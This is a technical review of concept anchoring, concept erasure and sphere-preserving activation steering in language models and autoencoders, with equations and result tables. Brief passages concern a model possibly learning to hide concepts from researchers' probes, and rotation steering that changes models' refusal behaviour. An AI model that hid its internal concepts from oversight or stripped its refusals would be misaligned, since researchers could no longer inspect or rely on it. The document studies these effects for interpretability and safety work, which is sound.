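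The second design, called *isolated*, adds two repulsive penalties: an anti-subspace penalty that pushes all colours out of the first coordinate, and an anti-anchor penalty that pushes them away from the direction opposite red. The repulsion is strong at first and falls almost to zero halfway through training, while the anchor takes over from about step 200. Ablation raised the error for red to 0.343 and left the error for cyan and the other test colours unchanged.

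Repulsion may not fully explain the result, because the isolated network also has an extra hidden layer on each side and a fifth latent coordinate. The fifth coordinate was probably necessary because colours vary in three independent ways. The surface of a sphere in four dimensions is three-dimensional, but reserving one of the four coordinates for red would leave the other colours only a two-dimensional surface.

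The match with one third is also weak evidence that red's replacement was random. The prediction is an average over random colours, but a given model turns red into one particular colour. Black, yellow and magenta each differ from red in one channel, so replacing red with any of them gives an error of exactly one third. The error of 0.343 does show that red is gone.

For colours near red, the error after ablation grew with the cube of their similarity to red ($R^2 = 0.98$). Fraser and Wielopolski observed this relationship but did not derive it, and they suspect that normalization causes it. A simple geometric calculation supports them. If a unit vector has similarity $c$ to red, removing its red component and rescaling the rest to length one moves it by a squared distance of $2(1 - \sqrt{1-c^2})$. This is 13% of the maximum at $c = 0.5$ and 40% at $c = 0.8$, which is closer to a cubic (13%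 and 51%) than to a quadratic (25% and 64%).

### Variation between runs

The errors of 0.284 and 0.343 come from the best of 60 runs. Fraser and Wielopolski scored each run on how selective the edit was, how well the network rebuilt colours and how closely the arrangement matched the intended one. They discarded any run that another run dominated on these measures. This left four anchored models and 22 isolated ones, and they chose the model with the most selective edit from each group.

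Across all 60 runs, the $R^2$ for selectivity was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression and 0.86 ± 0.15 for ablation. Because $R^2$ cannot exceed 1, a spread of 0.15 means ablation was much less selective in some runs. $R^2$ measures how closely the damage follows similarity to red, not how large the damage is, so a weak edit could still have a high $R^2$.

Choosing the best run is reasonable if a developer can check the result before using the model. Training 60 colour autoencoders takes very little compute, but training 60 large language models to find one with a removable concept would be too expensive.

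A later change may have made the selection unnecessary. *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring*, Fraser's fundraising and updates page on Manifund, reports that the variation between seeds disappears if the developer specifies where the deleted concept should go. This fits the explanation above, since the leftovers no longer determine the replacement colour.

### The missing control

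Neither the paper nor its appendices include an autoencoder without normalization, so the results show that anchoring can work on a sphere, but not how much of the success comes from the sphere and how much from the penalties.

The closest comparison is in *Experiment 2.3*, a September 2025 notebook from the same project. An earlier autoencoder only penalized vectors for straying from length one, while the new one normalized them exactly. The new autoencoder's reconstruction error was about ten times lower after a tenth of the training steps, and the effect of suppression varied more smoothly from one hue to the next.

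The notebook also tests another edit, which rotates vectors away from red while keeping them on the sphere. It worked about equally well in both models, although the experimenter had expected it to be more sensitive to length. These results all come from a single seed. The older model's vectors were also already close to length one, so the comparison is between exact and approximate unit length.

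*Experiment 1.8*, an earlier notebook, trained autoencoders with all 31 combinations of five penalties. Seven of the combinations had no term for length. The experiment was meant to show how each penalty affected the arrangement of colours, not to test whether an edit would work.

A proper control would take little compute. It would let the length vary, calculate the penalties from cosines, and apply the same edits to the same 60 seeds.

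### A first test in a transformer

Fraser has since applied the method to a transformer, with results posted in September 2026. The network is a simplified nGPT with four layers and 64-dimensional hidden states. It learns to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple" using 216 colours, and it is accurate even on pairs that were not in its training data.

Before adding any anchor, Fraser examined how the network represented colours. A linear probe fitted to every colour except one could locate the missing colour, so the network had learned the arrangement of colours from equations alone. But the unit-length constraint did not align this network's colours with any coordinate axis, so a developer could not have known in advance where to find them.

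The labels now apply to whole equations and don't identify which token is red. About 0.12% of the training lines have a label, and pure red accounts for 31% of the labelled lines. With the anchor penalty alone, red moved to the chosen axis, but the other colours moved with it. When the first colour in an equation was red, the states for the plus and equals signs also turned towards the anchor.

Two changes fixed most of this. An anti-subspace penalty pushed the other colours back, and a soft minimum replaced the plain average over tokens. If $d_i$ is the anchor penalty for token $i$ of $n$, the soft minimum is

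$$-\frac{1}{\omega}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\omega d_i}\right)$$

This concentrates the pull on tokens already close to the anchor. With $\omega = 5$, a token at 0.2 receives 89% of the total pull when the other four are at 0.9, compared with 20% under a plain average. According to the updates on Manifund, the soft minimum found the red colour in either position and was as selective as a version that was given the position. But only the gentlest setting reliably kept the gradation from red through reddish to other colours.

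Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored network's in every version. Probes could still locate the colours about as well as before, though that comparison was noisy. Fraser registered hypotheses before each of the six anchoring experiments, and several of the hypotheses failed. In the last experiment, the anchor no longer needed a schedule, but the anti-subspace penalty did. With a constant penalty of the same total strength, the gradation disappeared.

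These experiments show that training can put a concept in a chosen place, but they do not test whether the concept can then be removed. Fraser planned to work on suppression in the next stage, but no suppression or ablation results in transformers appear to be public as of early December 2026. The plan in *SCA2*, the project's code repository, also includes a test in which the network classifies equations as true or false. The aim is to stop the network from completing certain equations while preserving its ability to classify them.

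Removing a concept will be harder in a transformer. The autoencoder's decoder receives only the edited vector, but in a transformer, attention can copy red back from another token, and a later block can write it again. Anchoring a concept to an axis should help with one problem specific to nGPT, because unequal eigen learning rates turn most directions during later updates but do not turn the axes.

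### Objections and a rival method

Fraser and Wielopolski's subspace penalty addresses the objection that many concepts don't lie along a single direction. It reserves several coordinates and lets the concept take any shape inside them. In one experiment they confined vivid colours to a plane and then removed the plane. Suppression raised the errors for red, lime, cyan and purple by 0.14 to 0.26, and ablation by 0.16 to 0.33. Black, grey and white were unaffected. When a concept's shape is unknown, Fraser proposes reserving more coordinates than it is likely to need, but this is untested.

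Another objection is that training on a model's internal states could teach it to hide concepts from researchers. Fraser replies that the penalties only influence where the network represents a concept, never discourage it from representing one, and that the edits come after training. This is mostly convincing for the anchor, which rewards the network for making red visible. But the repulsive penalties also apply to red, and nothing penalizes an extra copy of red elsewhere in the state, which has room for one. A fair test would remove the anchored direction and then check whether a newly trained probe, or a little further training, could recover the concept.

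The most similar method is *gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. It also uses imperfect labels to place a concept in a known part of a network so that a developer can delete it later. Anchoring shapes the hidden states directly by adding terms to the loss, while gradient routing keeps the loss unchanged and masks the gradients so that labelled data updates only the chosen parts. Fraser argues on Manifund that anchoring has an advantage because developers can predict an edit's side effects from the geometry, whereas users of gradient routing have to measure them. The autoencoder results only partly support this. The geometry predicted which colours the edit would damage, but predicting the amount of damage required assumptions about the decoder, and nobody has tested an equivalent prediction in a transformer. Fraser plans to compare the two methods.

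### Emotions on a circle

Placing a concept in a readable shape can also make a network less accurate. Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, measured this drop in accuracy for emotions, which psychologists often arrange on a circle by how pleasant and how energetic they are. Their circle has 12 emotions spaced 30 degrees apart, with love opposite disgust and trust opposite fear.

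They added one transformer block, either an ordinary pre-norm block or an nGPT block, to a pretrained language model and trained it to turn a text into a vector that reflects the text's emotion. The anchoring study has no such comparison between block types. The comparison is limited, though, because both versions scale the final vector to length one and differ only inside the block.

Three losses shaped the vectors. SINCERE pushes texts with different labels apart, whatever the labels are. SoftCSE pushes less hard when two emotions are neighbours on the circle. CircularCSE, their own loss, sets a target for every pair. If $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the vectors of two texts whose emotions lie $\Delta\theta_{ij}$ apart on the circle, the loss is

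$$(e_i \cdot e_j - \cos\Delta\theta_{ij})^2$$

The table gives averages over four datasets. The clustering score, between 0 and 1, measures how well groups of nearby vectors match the emotion labels. The circle score is the correlation between distances among the vectors and distances in the psychological model.

| Pretrained model | Loss | Clustering, ordinary | Clustering, nGPT | Circle, ordinary | Circle, nGPT |
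|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mE5 | SINCERE | 0.760 | 0.744 | 0.317 | 0.221 |
| mE5 | SoftCSE | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.477 | 0.499 |
| mE5 | CircularCSE | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.757 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | SINCERE | 0.756 | 0.739 | 0.305 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | SoftCSE | 0.751 | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | CircularCSE | 0.643 | 0.659 | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SINCERE | 0.725 | 0.577 | 0.358 | 0.425 |
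| Llama-3.2-3B | SoftCSE | 0.710 | 0.516 | 0.548 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CircularCSE | 0.579 | 0.382 | 0.728 | 0.708 |

CircularCSE gives the most readable arrangement in nearly every case, but always the worst clustering. In many dimensions, SINCERE can place all 12 emotions about 90 degrees apart, whereas neighbouring emotions on a circle are only 30 degrees apart and easier to confuse. With few emotions, or after the vectors were compressed to a few dimensions, CircularCSE did about as well as the other losses or better. The weaker clustering therefore comes from forcing many categories into two dimensions, and it occurs with both kinds of block. CircularCSE also placed emotions absent from training in generally plausible positions.

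The nGPT block itself had mixed effects. It matched the circle better in seven of the nine comparisons but clustered worse in seven. Most of the clustering differences are small, but with Llama the score fell by 0.15 to 0.20. Yamauchi and Aizawa suggest that models trained to generate text store more information in vector length, which the nGPT block discards. The training settings could also be responsible, since the paper reports one learning rate for all its models and nGPT is sensitive to such choices. The experiments also used a single random seed.

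Yamauchi and Aizawa then examined the vectors inside both kinds of block on Qwen3-Embedding-4B by plotting them in two dimensions, preserving distances as far as possible. In the ordinary block, each emotion formed a long, straight cluster, as though it had its own direction. In the nGPT block, the clusters had complex curved shapes. They conclude that directions in the nGPT block represent mixtures of concepts.

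If they are right, unit length could make single concepts harder to find, contrary to the usual hope. But the straight clusters would partly disappear even if the nGPT block did not mix concepts, because scaling vectors to length one turns a line of vectors that differ only in length into a single point. Probes trained on both kinds of block would test for mixing better than pictures do.

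## Steering ordinary language models as if on a sphere

Researchers have started to steer ordinary language models as if their hidden states lay on a sphere, by rotating a state towards a concept while keeping its length fixed. Steering a normalized network amounts to the same operation. Nobody appears to have published steering results for nGPT, so these experiments are the best available guide to how steering would work in it. They cover models of up to 70 billion parameters, and one study separates the effect of angle from that of length.

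### Why rotate instead of adding

Adding a dose $a$ of a feature direction $s$ to a hidden state $h$ turns the state but also changes its norm. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, write the change as

$$\frac{\|h + as\|}{\|h\|} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{2a(h \cdot s) + a^2}{\|h\|^2}}$$

Adding a steering vector of length 5 to a state of norm 10 makes the state 24% longer if the cosine similarity between the two is 0.3, and 3% shorter if it is −0.3. You et al. suspect that such uncontrolled changes in length harm the model's representations. They also found little sign that length encodes the concept they wanted to steer. In each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average norms for true and false answers differed by less than 1%.

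*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) adds a practical reason to steer by angle: an angle means the same thing in every layer and can take any value. When steering adds a vector instead, the vector's size has to be retuned for each layer as norms grow. Suppressing a feature avoids this tuning but can only bring a state to 90 degrees from the feature, and pushing the state further can produce the opposite behaviour.

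Both papers also point out that RMSNorm makes blocks respond only to direction. This is a weaker argument for preserving length, because RMSNorm also removes the extra length that addition produces before the state enters a block. Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that adding a vector before normalization already acts as a rotation. Length affects only how far later blocks turn the state, so any benefit from preserving length must come from that effect.

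### Three ways to rotate a state

Vu and Nguyen rotate the state inside a fixed plane. To find the plane, they run two contrasting sets of prompts through the model and subtract the average states at every point where a block reads. Each point gives one candidate direction, and the candidate that most resembles the others becomes the first axis, $e_1$. The second axis, $e_2$, comes from the main way in which the candidates differ across layers. They then split a state into the part $p$ that lies in the plane and the remainder $q$, and replace $p$ with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle $\theta$:

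$$h' = q + \|p\|(\cos\theta\, e_1 + \sin\theta\, e_2)$$

Rotating the state (3, 4, 12) to 0 degrees in the plane of the first two coordinates gives (5, 0, 12), and rotating it to 180 degrees gives (−5, 0, 12). Its length stays at 13. But its score on $e_1$ can't exceed 5/13, or about 0.38, because most of this state lies outside the plane. An adaptive version rotates only states with a positive score on $e_1$. Vu and Nguyen edit the rescaled copy of the hidden state that each block reads, rather than the hidden state itself, so they have to repeat the edit at every block.

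You et al. rotate the whole state towards a single direction $s$, the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers. They use spherical linear interpolation, the exact formula that nGPT approximates with a straight line, to move the state a fraction $t$ of the angle towards $s$, then restore its original length. This method can reach any concept score, but at $t = 1$ the state would consist of $s$ alone.

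A gate sets $t$ separately for each token by comparing the state's similarity to $s$ with its similarity to $-s$. Their formula simplifies to

$$\delta = -\tanh(\kappa c), \qquad t = m\,\frac{\delta - \beta}{1 - \beta} \text{ if } \delta > \beta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $c$ is the concept score, $\kappa$ sets how sharply the gate responds, $\beta$ is a threshold and $m$ is the largest fraction allowed. With $\kappa = 5$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $m = 0.8$, a state with a score of −0.1 turns by 18 degrees and ends with a score of 0.21. A state with a positive score does not change.

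Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, keep all the examples instead of averaging them into one direction. "Riemannian" means that they measure distances and directions along the curved surface, not straight through space. At the current state $x$, scaled to length one, they average arrows that point along the sphere towards examples of the desired behaviour and away from examples of the undesired one. Scaling the average to length one gives a direction $w$, and the state moves along an arc of length $\Delta$:

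$$x \leftarrow \cos(\Delta)\,x + \sin(\Delta)\,w$$

The method takes several steps, recomputing $w$ after each one, and then restores the original length. Nearby examples get more weight, and the weights also depend on a *Schrödinger bridge*, the random process that turns the undesired population into the desired one while departing as little as possible from plain diffusion. The steps are shorter for states that already align with the desired behaviour, and they shrink to zero for prompts that have little in common with the examples.

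### Results on truthfulness and toxicity

Vu and Nguyen tested their method mainly on refusal, in six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The behaviour changed gradually with the angle. Accuracy on six small benchmarks stayed close to the unsteered level at nearly every angle, except in Qwen2.5-3B, where it dropped at angles between 160 and 280 degrees. When they rotated every state instead of only those with a positive score, the two smallest models often produced incoherent text, even though the rotation didn't change the length of any state. Vu and Nguyen suspect that small models have several features entangled in the chosen plane.

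You et al. tested whether rotation makes a model more truthful, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the one correct answer 34.2% of the time without steering, 38.5% with the best competing steering method, and 50.0% with their rotation. The rotation also raised its accuracy at choosing plausible causes and effects from 83% to 95%, and at choosing the right ending for a story from 75% to 89%. When the model wrote its own answers, a judge model rated 82% of them truthful with or without the rotation, but the share rated informative rose from 59% to 67%.

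Keeping the length fixed did not prevent oversteering. As You and colleagues raised the maximum rotation $m$ from 0.4 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of truthful answers rose from 49% to 97%, but the share of informative answers fell from 97% to 12%. The product of the two percentages, which is high only when both are high, peaked at $m = 0.5$.

The comparison with other steering methods doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because the gate also helps. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ungated rotation sharply lowered the quality of written answers once $m$ exceeded 0.6, while gated rotation kept quality stable up to $m = 1$. In a closer test, You et al. compared ungated rotation with addition at strengths that reduced the effective rank of the hidden states equally. Rotation still gave 8–10 points more accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

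The advantage was less clear when Dalili and colleagues tested both methods alongside their own, COBRAS. In the table, "addition" is the common method of adding the difference between two average states. The truthfulness score is the product of the truthful and informative percentages, and lower toxicity is better.

| Model | Truthfulness: unsteered | Addition | Spherical Steering | COBRAS | Toxicity: unsteered | Addition | Spherical Steering | COBRAS |
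|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 40.3 | 0.255 | 0.076 | 0.147 | 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 60.8 | 66.4 | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 68.1 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.123 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 61.4 | 69.7 | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.129 | 0.114 |

Spherical Steering beat addition on truthfulness only in Llama, and in Qwen it did worse than no steering. It reduced toxicity more than addition in two of the four models. Each method also badly damaged fluency in one model. Addition raised Falcon's *perplexity*, which is $e$ to the power of the average loss, from 15 to 76, and Spherical Steering raised Qwen's from 22 to 68. Neither method is clearly better on this evidence, and results on one or two models do not reliably predict results on the others.

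COBRAS scored best in seven of the eight comparisons, but it differs from the other methods in much more than its geometry. Performance fell when Dalili and colleagues replaced its spherical operations with straight-line ones in Llama, which is some direct support for working on the sphere. COBRAS's gate seems to matter at least as much as its geometry for protecting the model's other abilities. When the team fitted a simplified gate to four methods, including addition, all four kept close to the unsteered model's accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics, but the gate lowered their truthfulness scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

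### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva steered seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to find out which part of an edit causes its effect. Their four datasets cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (CivilComments) and sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB, both collections of film reviews). For each combination of model and dataset, every steering rule used the same feature direction and edited the state at the same layer, three quarters of the way through the model.

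Any state can be written as $h = r(cs + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,v)$, where $r$ is its norm, $c$ its concept score and $v$ a vector of length one perpendicular to $s$. The six rules change $r$ and $c$ in different ways:

| Rule | New state | Keeps the norm | Gives every token the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $h + as$, with one dose $a$ for all tokens | no | no |
| Rescaled addition | the same, scaled back to norm $r$ | yes | no |
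| Matched addition | $h + as$, with $a$ chosen per token to reach score $\gamma$ | no | yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | $h$ turned towards $s$ by the same angle for all tokens | yes | no |
| Rotation to a fixed score | $r(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v)$ | yes | yes |
| Rotation with scaled norm | $br(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v)$ | no, multiplied by $b$ | yes |

Matched addition and rotation to a fixed score produce states that point in exactly the same direction. Addition leaves the part of the state perpendicular to $s$ at its original size, so the new norm is

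$$r\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}}$$

For a state that starts with a score of 0, the norm grows by 5% at $\gamma = 0.3$, 15% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.7. Rotation keeps the norm fixed and shrinks the perpendicular component instead.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a fixed target score forces the largest turns on tokens unrelated to the concept. To reach a score of 0.5, a state that starts at 0.3 turns by 13 degrees, while an unrelated state that starts at 0 turns by 30. The paper instead makes the target proportional to how strongly the state already aligns with the feature. Aparin and Gaintseva edited every token, without a gate like the one You and colleagues used, so their rotation results are probably a harsh test of Spherical Steering.

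### Probes and the spread of norms

To find out where the concepts are stored, Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the raw hidden states, on those states scaled to length one, and on the norm alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of the probes on length-one states was within 0.9 percentage points of the accuracy on raw states. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the two accuracies on SST-2 were 92.4% and 92.5%. Probes on the norm alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

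This suggests that a network with unit-length states could represent these concepts without losing anything. The result is not very surprising, because the blocks of a pre-norm model can't detect the hidden state's length, so a concept stored there would be of little use to them. The result also covers only truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. It might not hold for a model's confidence, which some neurons regulate by lengthening the hidden state.

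The states lie only roughly on a sphere. In the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen models, the norms at the last token of a prompt typically varied by 10–15%, and in Gemma by far more. Norms were most uniform after the final block. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all the tokens of a prompt at the layer they steered, the standard deviation rose to between 100% and 479% of the mean, largely because the first token can have a huge norm. Dalili and colleagues measured a spread of only 2.5% to 7.3%, but only at the last token of prompts from one dataset, and in four models that did not include Gemma. Rotation doesn't require the states to share a sphere, since each state can keep its own norm.

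### How length affects fluency

Aparin and Gaintseva next held the concept score fixed and changed only the norm. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, averaged over models and datasets. A multiple of 2 means the steered model gives the correct next token half the probability the unsteered model does, on average. The last column gives the change in the task score, in percentage points, when the norm stays the same.

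| Concept score | Norm × 0.9 | Norm unchanged | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 | Task gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

At a score of 0.7, raising the norm by 20% lowered perplexity by a factor of 1.8, while the task scores for all four norms stayed within 2.5 points of each other. The largest norm gave the lowest perplexity in every fold of the data at this score, and the same held for the 70-billion-parameter model alone. So the angle largely determines the effect on the concept, while the norm affects whether the text stays fluent.

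However, this improvement comes at a steering strength too high to be practical. Even with the longer norm, perplexity is 83.5 times the unsteered level, and the task gain is smaller than at a score of 0.3. Most of the benefit is available at 0.3, where perplexity rises by about 70% and the norm hardly matters. The best norm at high scores may also be above 1.2, the largest value tested.

Matched addition fits the same pattern. At high scores, it kept perplexity lower and preserved more accuracy on a general knowledge test than rotation to a fixed score did. Its states point in the same direction as the rotated ones but are longer.

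Addition and rescaled addition also differ only in length, yet they performed almost identically, so norm doesn't always matter, even for strong edits. Rotation by a fixed angle raised perplexity much more than rescaled addition, although both preserve the norm and had the same average score. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that it matters how an edit is spread across tokens. One possible reason is that the first token's state has a huge norm, so a fixed dose barely turns it, while a fixed angle or a fixed score turns it as much as any other state. They did not test this, but it would be easy to check by leaving the first token unedited.

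These experiments used one layer per model, one random seed and two folds of the data. The perplexity differences at high scores are too large and consistent to be noise, but small differences in task score could be noise.

### Whether nGPT has the same control

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more capacity to hold the steered concept alongside everything else. But RMSNorm removes the extra length from the next block's input. A simpler explanation is that length changes the size of the edited state relative to what later blocks add to it.

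Suppose that an edit leaves the state $bh$ and that later blocks write $o_1, o_2, \dots$ The final state then points in the direction of

$$h + \frac{o_1 + o_2 + \cdots}{b}$$

Scaling the state by $b$ divides the relative contribution of every later block by $b$, a reduction of 17% at $b = 1.2$. Blocks that read a badly distorted state probably write distorted outputs, so giving them less weight could limit the damage. This would also explain why the effect is so small at low scores, where the blocks still work normally.

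A researcher can't lengthen a hidden state in nGPT, but adjusting the eigen learning rates $\alpha$ may provide the same control. Each update adds $(1-\alpha)h$ to $\alpha$ times the block's proposal, so the ratio $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ sets the balance between the current state and the proposal. Dividing this ratio by $b$ should have the same effect as lengthening the state by a factor of $b$ in a pre-norm model. With $b = 1.2$, a rate of 0.20 becomes 0.17 and a rate of 0.32 becomes 0.28. This equivalence is an inference from the two update rules, and nobody appears to have tested it.

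The two controls would differ in how often the researcher has to apply them. A pre-norm state that has been lengthened once stays longer through all the remaining blocks. nGPT returns the state to length one after each update, so the researcher would have to change the balance at every later block, and only for the tokens being steered. Because nGPT has a separate rate for each coordinate, the cleanest way to change the balance is to leave the rates alone and multiply the old state's term, $(1-\alpha)h$, by $b$ before normalizing.

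Changing the balance would also make the edit last longer. With $b = 1.2$, the share of a concept score that remains after ten layers would rise from 27% to about 40%, under the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation. A researcher would have to separate any gain in fluency from the effect of this stronger steering. nGPT might also respond badly, because it was trained with only one fixed balance, whereas an ordinary model processes states of many different lengths.

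### Concepts on curved surfaces

Fixing a state's norm and concept score still leaves thousands of dimensions free. Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether those dimensions matter by tilting $v$, the part of the state perpendicular to the feature, while keeping the norm and score the same. Tilting it by 6 degrees raised perplexity by about 5%, and by 11 degrees, about 22%. So points on the sphere with the same score can give quite different perplexities.

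*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* proposes a related reason why one direction steers some texts well and others badly. Some sectors of a certain plane help activate a concept, while others suppress or delay it. Researchers can estimate the plane from the usual difference vectors, but not the sectors.

Natural hidden states probably occupy only a small part of the sphere, and for some concepts that part is a simple curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, which lie around a loop. A *manifold* is such a curve or surface, in any number of dimensions. The researchers then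 moved the hidden state from one day to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve.

Along the curve, the model's answer shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports in its plain-language account, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, that some of the tokens predicted on this path weren't days. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without steering. On average across days, months, letters and ages, they strayed 2.8 times as far on the straight path as on the curve.

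They also worked in the opposite direction, searching for hidden states that would make the outputs change naturally. The search did not use the fitted curve, but the path it found followed the curve fairly closely for days ($R^2 = 0.77$, compared with 0.42 for a straight line) and less closely for ages (0.47, compared with 0.24). This makes it less likely that the curve is an artefact of the fitting method.

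Wurgaft and colleagues compared their method with straight paths and not with rotation, but rotation would probably have the same problem as straight paths. If two states have the same length, scaling every point on the straight line between them to that length gives the arc that a rotation follows. RMSNorm already does this scaling before each block, so the blocks would receive the same directions on both paths.

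Fixing the length is not enough to preserve what a vector represents. Suppose the days of the week form a circle of radius 0.6, centred 0.8 from the origin along the axis perpendicular to its plane. Every point on the circle has length 1, so the whole circle lies on the unit sphere. Take two opposite points, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). The midpoint of a direct rotation between them is (1, 0, 0), which has the right length but contains no information about the day. The midpoint of the path along the circle is (0.8, 0, 0.6), which still represents a definite time of the week.

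The unit sphere in 4,096 dimensions is a 4,095-dimensional surface, while the curve for the days is one-dimensional. Giving an edited state a natural length therefore doesn't ensure that it stays on the curve, although every state on the curve has a natural length. The same would be true in nGPT, so its users would also need to know the shape of a concept before moving a state along it. Concept anchoring would help by confining that shape to known coordinates during training.

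*Curveball Steering* (2026) describes a similar failure in synthetic data, with two classes of points on patches of a hypersphere. As the patches became more curved, linear steering pushed points off them and eventually broke down, while a nonlinear method remained stable. However, curved paths are harder to find for some concepts than for others. For days of the week, a researcher knows the values and their order in advance and can average many examples of each, but nobody has such a list for a concept like honesty.

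### Erasing a concept without leaving the surface

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) applies the same idea to removing a concept and does not require knowing the concept's shape. It trains a small nonlinear probe to detect the concept and computes the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. Moving a state in that direction could take it far from any natural state, so the method finds the state's nearest neighbours among unedited states, computes the main directions in which those neighbours vary, and keeps only the part of the move that lies along them. Each step is short compared with the distance to the neighbours. The method repeats this many times and retrains the probe every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious trace of a concept can expose others.

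They tested the method on 13 language models and three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety), as well as on image features. *Leakage* is the accuracy of a probe newly trained after the edit, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, in percentage points. Each test also tracks a second concept that the edit should preserve, such as a person's profession when the target is gender.

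Avitan and colleagues allowed the second concept to lose at most three points of accuracy. Under that limit, LEACE, a standard linear method, left 18.6 points of leakage. The best version of their own method left none on average and met the limit in 37 of the 39 language tests. A variant that moved freely through the whole space left 9.8 points and met the limit in 30. This is much stronger evidence about removal than a single projection can give, because the fresh probe could detect nonlinear traces of the concept.

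The comparison with the free variant may exaggerate the benefit of staying on the surface, because the free variant also lacked the limit on step length and used one step setting for all states. That setting multiplies a state's component along the chosen direction, so the same value can move a state much further in one direction than in another. A variant with free directions but equally short steps would be a fairer control.

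The method also takes about eight minutes on a modern GPU for the gender concept, compared with seconds for LEACE. Avitan and colleagues measured what probes could recover from the edited states, but did not put those states back into the model. Their results show that a concept can become undetectable with little damage to a chosen neighbouring concept, but they do not show how the model would behave after the edit.
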